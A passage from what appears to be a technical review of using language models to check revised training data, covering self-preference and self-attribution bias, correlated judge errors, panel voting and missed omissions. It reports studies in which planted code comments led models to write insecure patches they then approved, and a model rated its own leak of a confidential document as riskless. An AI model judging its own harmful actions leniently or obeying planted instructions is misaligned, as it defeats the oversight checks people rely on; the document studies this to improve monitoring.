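| Parameters (billions) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
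| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model preferred its own worse answers half the time and other models' worse answers just as often, which is consistent with guessing. The larger models wrongly preferred their own answers less often, but a larger share of those mistakes came from a bias towards their own work. The 32-billion-parameter model would have made about half as many of these mistakes if it had judged its own answers as it judged other models'. The advice to use a large judge therefore still looks sound, although it is the larger judges that show a real preference for their own answers.

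Across all 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. This average is not a reliable guide to any particular model. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers to factual questions 65.4% of the time, and an excess of 23.3 points remained after the control. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own poor summaries than for other models' poor summaries.

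The control also matters less for a gate than for the debate about narcissism, because a bad revision does the same damage whether the reviewer missed the fault or favored the style. The cause does affect the remedy. If the reviewer can't detect the fault, replacing the reviewer with an equally weak model from another company will not help much, but a stronger model might.

### Some models mark themselves down

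Later work suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two strong models score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with similarly scored ones from other models, in both orders. They counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted the rate at which it chose the same answer both times when comparing two answers by other models.

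Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its family predicted its bias. One version of DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 0.024, and a later version had a bias of 0.226. A developer who upgrades the reviewer therefore can't assume that the old model's test result applies to the new one.

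A model that scores its own text too low may catch more bad revisions, but it may also reject more good ones.

Two simple remedies have mixed support. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges defended their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so even less often. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and the Qwen models became more biased. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that reasoning first sometimes made matters slightly worse.

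The other remedy, judging one quality at a time, did better. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked four biased models to choose the more relevant answer, then the more accurate one, and so on through five qualities. The answer chosen most often won. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, though a 70% fall in one model accounts for much of that average. The method resembles the checklist described in the previous section, so the result offers a little evidence that checklists are more than convenient.

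### Disguising the author

If a model prefers its own text because it recognises the style, changing the style should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using questions about long stories and articles. Each judge saw its own answer, with a short explanation, beside another model's. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges that recognised their own text were also more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63).

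A separate model then replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Mistral-Small picked the right answer in 34% of such cases, up from 27%, and three other models gained about three points each. The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse, since people who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality. But the gains were modest, and Mistral-Small still chose its own wrong answer about two times in three.

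Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew. Their explanation is that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with, which contains its own mistake.

This is the nearest thing in the literature to evidence for the repeated misreading. It isn't conclusive, because the judge was rewriting a correct answer that it disagreed with and may have damaged the answer. If it did, the rewrite was a bad revision of the kind a reviewer is supposed to catch.

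Having a neutral model restyle both answers reduces self-preference bias but doesn't eliminate it. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. A humorous style lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.4 to 5.9.

Disguising a text by rewording it, whatever its merits for choosing between answers, is awkward for checking revisions because the wording is what the reviewer has to check. Changing "may" to "could" is harmless, but changing it to "should" adds an error, and accidentally restoring a lost hedge hides an existing one. The reviewer would also be judging a different text from the one that enters training.

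Style may matter less when a model judges its own paraphrases than in the studies above, where the judge chooses between its own text and another author's. In many pipelines the same model wrote both the original and the revised answer, so a bias toward its own style would not obviously favour either. The risk is greater when a person or another model wrote the original.

### Leniency towards the previous message

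The evidence on self-attribution is closer to what happens in a pipeline, because it holds the text fixed and changes only where it appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, a study from March 2026, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on writing code, using a computer and handling confidential information. A model produced some piece of work and rated it for correctness or risk in one of three arrangements:

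- **New context:** the work appears in a user's message at the start of a fresh conversation.
- **Previous turn:** the work appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and the rating in a single reply.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote and rated patches for real software bugs, and automated tests established which patches worked. When it rated them in a new context, a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). This fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same turn. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so a check that accepts patches above a fixed rating would let more failing patches through.

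The effects on safety judgements were sometimes larger. The group planted code comments with instructions to do something insecure, and kept the cases in which the model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a test involving company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason for longer did not consistently help.

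The bias was strongest when a model judged work it had just produced. It was usually much smaller or absent for other models' work. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in all three arrangements, even though the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. However, some models still showed the bias toward other models' work when judging stored computer-use scenarios.

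Suppose a developer collects a few hundred revisions from various models, has people label them, and measures how well the reviewer catches the bad ones when each is pasted in as the reviewer's previous message. The reviewer may therefore do very well on this test but noticeably worse in production, where it judges revisions it has just written. To find out, the developer needs to test the reviewer on its own fresh revisions, in the exact prompt format the pipeline uses.

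### The words "your own"

Telling a model who wrote a text seems to affect its judgment less than placing the text in one of the model's own turns. Khullar and colleagues put identical insecure code patches in a user's message and varied the stated author. Average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) found that labels do affect models' judgments. To avoid the question of writing style, the experiment had models select items instead of writing text. Ten models each repeatedly picked 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

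Without labels, most models scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The group then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strictly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings for each quality to just two neighbouring scores. The difference fell to 0.003 points, so the models showed almost no self-preference when there was no style to recognise.

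The group then chose pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored about equally. It showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label added 0.43 points, and it made no significant difference who had really made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. For six of them, "own" raised scores above the unlabelled level and "other" lowered scores below it.

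A follow-up with research proposals found a smaller effect on overall scores, 0.196 points on a ten-point scale. In that study, the "own" label raised novelty scores and lowered feasibility scores.

These results conflict less with Khullar and colleagues' than the headline findings suggest. On the seven-point scale, 0.43 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a ten-point scale is 5%. Khullar and colleagues called a spread of that size small beside the effect of putting the patch in the model's own turn, while Chae and colleagues had no larger effect to compare theirs with. The task probably matters too, because a label can sway a judgement of originality more easily than a judgement of whether a patch opens a security hole. In any case, a reviewer rarely needs to know who wrote a revision, so the label can be left out without harm.

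### A second look in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests more directly whether a new conversation helps a model find errors. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways, three times each. F1 combines recall, the share of planted errors that the model found, with precision, the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

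| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over the single review, based on one run. In the revised version, Song discards one of the three same-session runs because most of its recorded findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the results files. With that run included, the fresh session would have significantly outperformed all three alternatives.

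The comparison is also hard to interpret because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the scoring program matched complaints against Korean descriptions. This mismatch may have disadvantaged the fresh sessions, but reviewing in English may have helped them.

Recall is the most relevant measure for someone building a gate, since it is the closest to the catch rate. The single same-session review was slightly ahead on recall. The fresh session's advantage came from making fewer false complaints. Every arrangement found fewer than three in ten of the planted errors.

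The experimenter added the errors after the model had written the text, so the experiment can't show whether a model would defend its own mistakes or misread the same passage twice. The reviewer also worked in a "text only" arrangement, with no original to compare against, whereas a revision check has to show the reviewer both versions.

Song cites stronger evidence for using a fresh session. Ken Tsui found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Together with Khullar and colleagues' results, this makes a reasonable case for moving the check to a new conversation, although *Cross-Context Review* adds little to that case.

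### From better answers to the same meaning

In nearly all of this research, a model judges which answer is better, whether some work is correct, or whether to approve it. None of the experiments above has a model judge whether its own paraphrase keeps the meaning of a source, then compares its verdicts with human labels and with another model's verdicts. Such comparisons appear to be scarce. The paraphrase study by Lemesle and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes close, because Mistral 7B judged human-labelled pairs that it had helped to write. But the averages given there combine its own paraphrases with another model's, so they can't show whether it judged its own more leniently.

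How well the findings carry over is therefore a matter of judgement. Self-preference and the effect of labels seem likely to weaken when the question is whether a figure or a warning is still there, because the answer depends less on taste. Self-attribution seems more likely to persist, since it appeared in judgements of whether code works. The repeated misreading has the least direct evidence but may matter most for paraphrases, because a reviewer that misunderstands the original cannot reliably compare the revision with it.

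A developer can measure the problem by having two models revise answers and then review both sets. Suppose people find 50 bad revisions by model A and 50 by model B, and the reviewers pass the following numbers of them (invented):

| Reviewer | Passes of A's 50 | Passes of B's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 15 |
| Model B | 20 | 15 |

Model A passes 25 of its own bad revisions but only 15 of B's, which looks like leniency towards its own work. But B passes 20 of A's bad revisions and 15 of its own, so A's errors may just be harder to spot. Subtracting B's difference from A's gives (25 − 15) − (20 − 15) = 5, which is the two models' leniency towards their own work, added together. Roytburg and colleagues' control uses much the same reasoning, which is applied here to revisions.

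With only 50 bad revisions from each model, a difference of five could easily arise by chance. If 3% of revisions are bad, people would have to label about 1,700 from each model to find even 50. The expense may be one reason such comparisons are hard to find.

### Same session, fresh session or different model

Checking in the same session leaves all three causes in place. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be large and that ordinary tests will tend to miss it. A follow-up question is easy to write, and the system can reuse its processing of the earlier messages, but these savings seem unlikely to be worth the loss of accuracy for data that a model will learn from.

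If a model checks its own paraphrases, a fresh session is a sensible minimum. One user message can contain the original answer, the revised answer, the reviser's instruction and the consistency criterion, without the reviser's reasoning or any mention of who wrote what. This deals with self-attribution, but not with a misreading that the model will make every time it sees the passage.

Only a different model has much chance of catching that misreading, and even it may make the same mistake, since models from different developers share some errors. It also has to be good enough at the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models which did better on a task were generally better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on their three tests. Suppose a strong model in a fresh session catches 80% of other models' bad revisions but only 70% of its own. A weaker model that catches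 60% of the strong model's bad revisions would let more through, even if it was impartial. A different model of similar strength is the better choice if one is available. Otherwise, the developer should probably keep the strong model and have people read a sample of the revisions it passes.

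## Whether reviewers from other models add independent judgement

A reviewer from another developer seems like an obvious safeguard because it isn't judging its own text. Every model tested on medical images in *Verification Mirage* (2026) accepted its own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. An outside reviewer might also understand a passage that the reviser misread.

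The second benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models may well make some of the same mistakes.

### Models that share an error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. A rate above 33% is not surprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. When both models were wrong, more accurate pairs chose the same wrong option more often, even if the models came from different companies.

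The group then used one model's answers to mark the others'. This judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever its own answer had the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. A reviewer of revised answers has an easier job because it can look at the original, but it can still share the reviser's misreading.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine judge models to mark written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

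### How many votes a panel is worth

The correlation between two reviewers' errors, written ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For n reviewers with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of reviewers is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the panel's average error. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. That gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 10 / 2.854, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

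In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used a task closer to a revision check. Nine models from seven families read pairs of short texts and judged whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. A consistency check involves making much the same judgement twice, once in each direction. Each pair had labels from 100 people, so the standard didn't depend on how strict one annotator was.

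On 1,000 pairs from one collection, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second collection, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 independent votes, and it was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best judge.

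Many of these pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli counts a judge as wrong whenever it departs from the majority of the 100 people. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimated that ten people drawn from the same pool of labels were worth 5.8 and 4.8 votes on the two collections, so people share errors too, but apparently fewer than the models do.

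Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on similar tasks and found that together they were worth about two votes on the measure closest to Kohli's. Two other measures, which compare the models' votes with the full spread of human labels, gave values between 2.3 and 6.5.

A panel with a higher effective number of votes can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tested three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they provided only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of items. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models provided 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5%.

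### Two reviewers at one gate

Suppose a gate accepts a revision only if two reviewers both accept it. If each misses a share m of the bad revisions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 40% of bad revisions (m = 0.4) and their misses are independent, both would miss 16%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.21, both would miss 0.16 + 0.21 × 0.24, or about 21%. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 29%.

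The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 revisions, in which 30 were bad and one reviewer wrongly rejected 20 of the 970 good ones. It assumes that the second reviewer is as accurate as the first, and that the two reviewers' wrongful rejections are as correlated as their misses.

| Gate | Bad revisions accepted (of 30) | Good revisions rejected (of 970) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 20 |
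| Both must accept, independent errors | 4.8 | 40 |
| Both must accept, correlation 0.21 | 6.3 | 35 |
| Both must accept, correlation 0.56 | 8.8 | 29 |

At a correlation of 0.21, the second reviewer is still worth having. It nearly halves the number of bad revisions that get through, lowering the residual error rate from 1.2% to about 0.7%, but it also rejects 15 more good ones. At a correlation of 0.56, it stops only about three more bad revisions and rejects nine more good ones.

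Hossain and colleagues measured these correlations on choices between two answers and counted every kind of error. The gate, however, depends on how often two reviewers miss the same bad revisions, which none of the studies here measured on revised training data. A developer with labelled examples can estimate this by taking the bad revisions one reviewer missed and counting how many the other also missed. In this example, the share would be 40% if the reviewers were independent and about 53% at a correlation of 0.21.

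### Which second model to add

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. One fresh-session review by the model that wrote the work, combined with one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third developer, did no better on its own than the original model.

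Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that who developed a model matters less than one might expect. The errors of strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between strong and small models was only 0.07, which might seem like a reason to add a small model to a strong one.

However, a poor judge can also have a low correlation with other reviewers. A reviewer that tossed a coin would have zero correlation with every other reviewer, and requiring its approval would block half the remaining bad revisions and half the good ones. The small models picked the better answer about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of their apparent independence is probably noise. Whether a small model helps depends on how many good revisions it would reject, which the correlation doesn't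 measure.

### Unanimity, a majority or a person

Majority voting reduces wrongful rejections much more than it reduces missed errors. Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 40% of bad revisions. A majority vote would miss 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%, of them, barely better than a single reviewer. But it would wrongly reject only about one of the 970 good revisions. Requiring all three reviewers to accept a revision would cut the misses to 6% but reject about 59 good revisions.

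If each reviewer misses more than half of the bad revisions, a majority vote tends to miss even more. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) seem to have found such a case in *Beyond Consensus*, where 14 models checked feedback on students' faulty programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

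Rejecting any feedback that at least four models objected to raised the share of invalid feedback caught to 30.9%, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so for every 1,000 items this rule would reject about 23 invalid ones and 42 valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and another dataset might need a different one.

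Even with newer models, a majority filter can leave a fair number of labels that people dispute. *ToolHACE* (2026) kept an example if at least two of three models confirmed its label. When people checked 500 examples, they agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the category, and most of the labels they disputed were borderline.

Sending disagreements to a person is a good way to save revisions that unanimity would reject. In the two-reviewer example with a correlation of 0.21, the reviewers disagree on about 42 of the 1,000 revisions, 11 bad and 31 good. A person who judged all 42 correctly would reduce the good revisions rejected from 35 to four or five. The number of bad revisions accepted would stay at 6.3, because the person never sees those that both reviewers passed.

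*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) used three models to judge whether companies had complied with accounting standards. It prioritised the 8,839 items on which the models disagreed for human labelling and set aside the 11,161 unanimous ones for training without human review. Any error that all three models shared would therefore go into the training data.

As a precaution, *AudioProcessBench* (2026) also had two people read a random 200 of the items on which its two models agreed. It reports over 95% agreement on where the errors were, but that figure seems to compare the two people with each other, so it doesn't show how often the models were right.

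The person settling disagreements also gets the hardest cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree most on texts that also divide people. Some of those disagreements will reflect a vague criterion more than a reviewer's mistake, and rewriting the criterion may be better than continuing to ask the person to settle each case.

Another option is to have a cheap reviewer decide the cases it is confident about and pass the doubtful ones to a stronger model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time despite their different design, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.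 Passing on the doubtful cases saved money, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable thresholds.

### Paraphrases that every judge accepted

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of unanimity on reworded text in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase test questions and then judge whether each paraphrase asked exactly the same thing. A small model trained to recognise entailment also had to find that the question and its paraphrase entailed each other. People agreed with this pipeline 92.4% of the time on school mathematics problems.

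The group then kept only paraphrases that a second language model also accepted, and agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The average number of paraphrases left per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

By a rough estimate, GPT-5 rejected between one and two good paraphrases for every bad one when it was the second judge, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected six or seven. The estimate assumes that people would have rejected 7.6% of the paraphrases the pipeline originally accepted and 2.3% of those that survived the second judge, whichever model that was. Developers who can easily generate more paraphrases may not mind losing the good ones.

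Both judges came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reviewer from another developer would have done better. It does suggest that a second judge can remove bad paraphrases even when it comes from the same company as the first.

### What agreement is evidence of

When reviewers agree, they are more likely to be right. In Kohli's first collection, unanimous verdicts were correct 90.9% of the time and split ones 63.1%. But the unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

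Models sometimes make the same error because they share a habit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined 198 science problems and found six on which every model gave the same wrong answer. It set two aside and traced the other four to common conventions or assumptions, such as reporting a heat of formation per mole. Models that check revisions might similarly share a habit of treating hedges as padding. If every reviewer did this, they would all approve a revision that dropped a "may", and no voting rule would catch the error.

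Models can also agree with one another much more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the human consensus.

A high agreement rate can be a bad sign. In the two-reviewer example, independent reviewers would agree on about 946 of the 1,000 revisions. Reviewers with a correlation of 0.21 would agree on about 958 but let more bad revisions through. Without human labels, the correlated pair would look more reliable.

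Agreement between two checks is probably stronger evidence when they work in different ways. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts with those of a rule-based grader. People reviewed a sample of 49 records that both had accepted and confirmed all of them, though with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. For revised answers, the second check could be a simple program that tests whether every figure in the original also appears in the revision. It would miss a dropped "may", but it would not be affected by reading habits that two language models share.

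## Content that disappears in revision

A program can check that every figure in the original is still in the revision because someone has told it what to look for. A reviewer asked whether anything is missing has to work that out itself. It can check a sentence in the revision for added claims by looking for support in the original, but to find an omission it has to identify each item in the original worth keeping and search the whole revision for it.

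If a reviewer catches additions more often than omissions, most of the bad revisions left in the dataset can be omissions. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 18 of 30 bad revisions. Suppose 15 of the 30 had added content and 15 had lost content, and the reviewer caught 14 of the additions but only 4 of the omissions. Its catch rate would still be 60%, but 11 of the 12 bad revisions that entered training would be omissions. Retries could make this worse, because a reviser that receives feedback only about additions can pass review by writing less.

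### Why a gap is hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. On poems, three of the models had F1 scores between 30% and 74%. When asked to find inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead, the same three scored nearly 99.5%. The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to spot than additions, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem, while a reviser's additions usually fit their surroundings.

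A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on other parts of its input as it processes each word. The group's explanation is that a deleted line leaves nothing in the edited copy for attention to pick out. When the group put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A revision check can't use such markers, because anyone able to place them would already know what was missing.

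Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for using them to catch a single lost warning. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. An ordinary file-comparison program finds every exact deletion without a model, but it is little help once a reviser has reworded every sentence.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed answer keys, the lists of answers that count as correct. The models noticed wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. With false alarms on intact keys subtracted, the detection rates were 30 points for additions and 9 for omissions, which narrows the gap to about threefold. The reviewer of a key has to think of the missing entry unaided, but the reviewer of a revision has an easier task because the original contains everything that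 could have gone missing.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The most detailed measurements come from medicine, where AI "scribes" turn consultations into clinical notes and a judge model can compare each note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially, tested whether such judges notice when a fact is missing.

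They first needed notes that were known to be complete. Doctors' own notes wouldn't do, because the group's audit found that all 98 differed from their transcripts in some material way. The group therefore built pairs of notes as follows:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list.
2. The group used the list to repair the doctor's note, which became the clean note.
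3. A model mapped every place where the clean note stated each fact, and the group deleted one fact to make the flawed note.
4. Models from two companies checked that the deletion had worked, that no other fact had gone and that the note still read naturally.

The test set has 293 pairs in which the flawed note omits a fact and 202 in which it adds or alters one. Most of the omission pairs came from this procedure, but all the others came from an earlier build. The gap between the two kinds of error was slightly wider when only the newly built omissions were counted, so the difference in construction probably doesn't explain the gap.

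The eight judge designs differed in three ways. Every prompt asked whether the transcript supported the note, and some also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. The group asked it once, or asked eight times and combined the answers. The judge in every design was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no reasoning before the answer.

For each design, the group calculated a paired score:

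paired score = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

A judge that can't tell the notes apart scores 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the four designs instructed to look for omissions scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on them. The table breaks down the omission results for the best design.

| Omissions | Pairs | Paired score |
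|---|---|---|
| No trace of the fact left | 150 | 0.690 |
| A fragment left | 86 | 0.607 |
| A full restatement left elsewhere | 57 | 0.526 |
| Critical: could change care or endanger the patient | 151 | 0.683 |
| Supporting: weakens the record | 103 | 0.586 |
| Peripheral: no clinical consequence | 39 | 0.568 |

The judge did better on serious omissions, but how much of the fact survived made a larger difference.

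Even these scores overstate how well a judge performs in ordinary use, where it has no clean note for comparison. When the group counted flags on single notes, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. The two designs with a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

Some of this weakness comes from the model and its settings. A Gemini judge with one of the same prompts flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones. Letting GPT-5.4 reason raised one prompt's paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, on a subset of the pairs. In both cases the judge was still much better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions, so that gap is a more reliable finding than the near-chance scores.

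Explicitly asking for omissions helped a little. The prompt for one judge already in use said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. A separate question about lost content, like DataOrchestra's, is a similar instruction, but the reviewer still has to find the loss.

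### Listing the facts before checking them

Two methods did substantially better, and both have the judge list the source's facts and then look for each one in the note.

The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, leaving about 38. A third reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. If any are marked absent, a final call rechecks those facts and can overrule a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

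The second is a single prompt that tells the judge to list the important facts before checking the note. Fox and colleagues got it by having an automatic optimiser rewrite a judge's prompt. It did poorly until they gave the judge room to reason, which let it carry out the instruction. Clean notes then nearly always scored 10 out of 10, so they flagged any note that scored lower in at least two of three runs.

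| | Best of the eight designs | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired score on added or altered content | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.036 | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

The single prompt catches more, but three runs would cost about $0.14, and its score alone, unlike the pipeline's output, doesn't identify the missing fact. Running the pipeline on 100,000 revised answers would cost about $45,000 at these prices, though most answers are much shorter than a consultation. Listing and grading account for nine-tenths of that cost, and a developer can reuse the list when a reviser tries again.

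On the same subset of pairs, adding the list of facts to an ordinary judge's prompt raised the paired score on omissions only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact gave 0.79.

The gate should also use those separate verdicts, not their average. Flawed notes still contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for clean notes, because losing one fact out of 38 barely changes the total. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions in the subset, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

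A cruder method, which used different prompts and a different model to list facts from the transcript, had a paired score of 0.80, similar to the pipeline's. This makes it less likely that the pipeline succeeds because the group built its test the same way, by listing facts.

### What the two methods miss

Both methods miss most omissions. Even among critical omissions, the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. When the note still stated the omitted fact in full elsewhere, the pipeline caught none of 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four. In nearly all of these cases, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Someone who read the whole note could still find the fact, so some of these omissions may not need a flag. In a training answer, whether the omission matters depends on where the remaining mention appears, because a warning at the end may come too late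 for someone who follows the steps in order.

The pipeline is also poor at catching additions, because a revision can contain an invented fact and still include every listed one. It needs a second reviewer that checks the facts in the revision against the original.

The thresholds didn't carry over to notes from scribe products in use. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the review missed. After the group reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others.

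Those notes came from a companion survey, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people.

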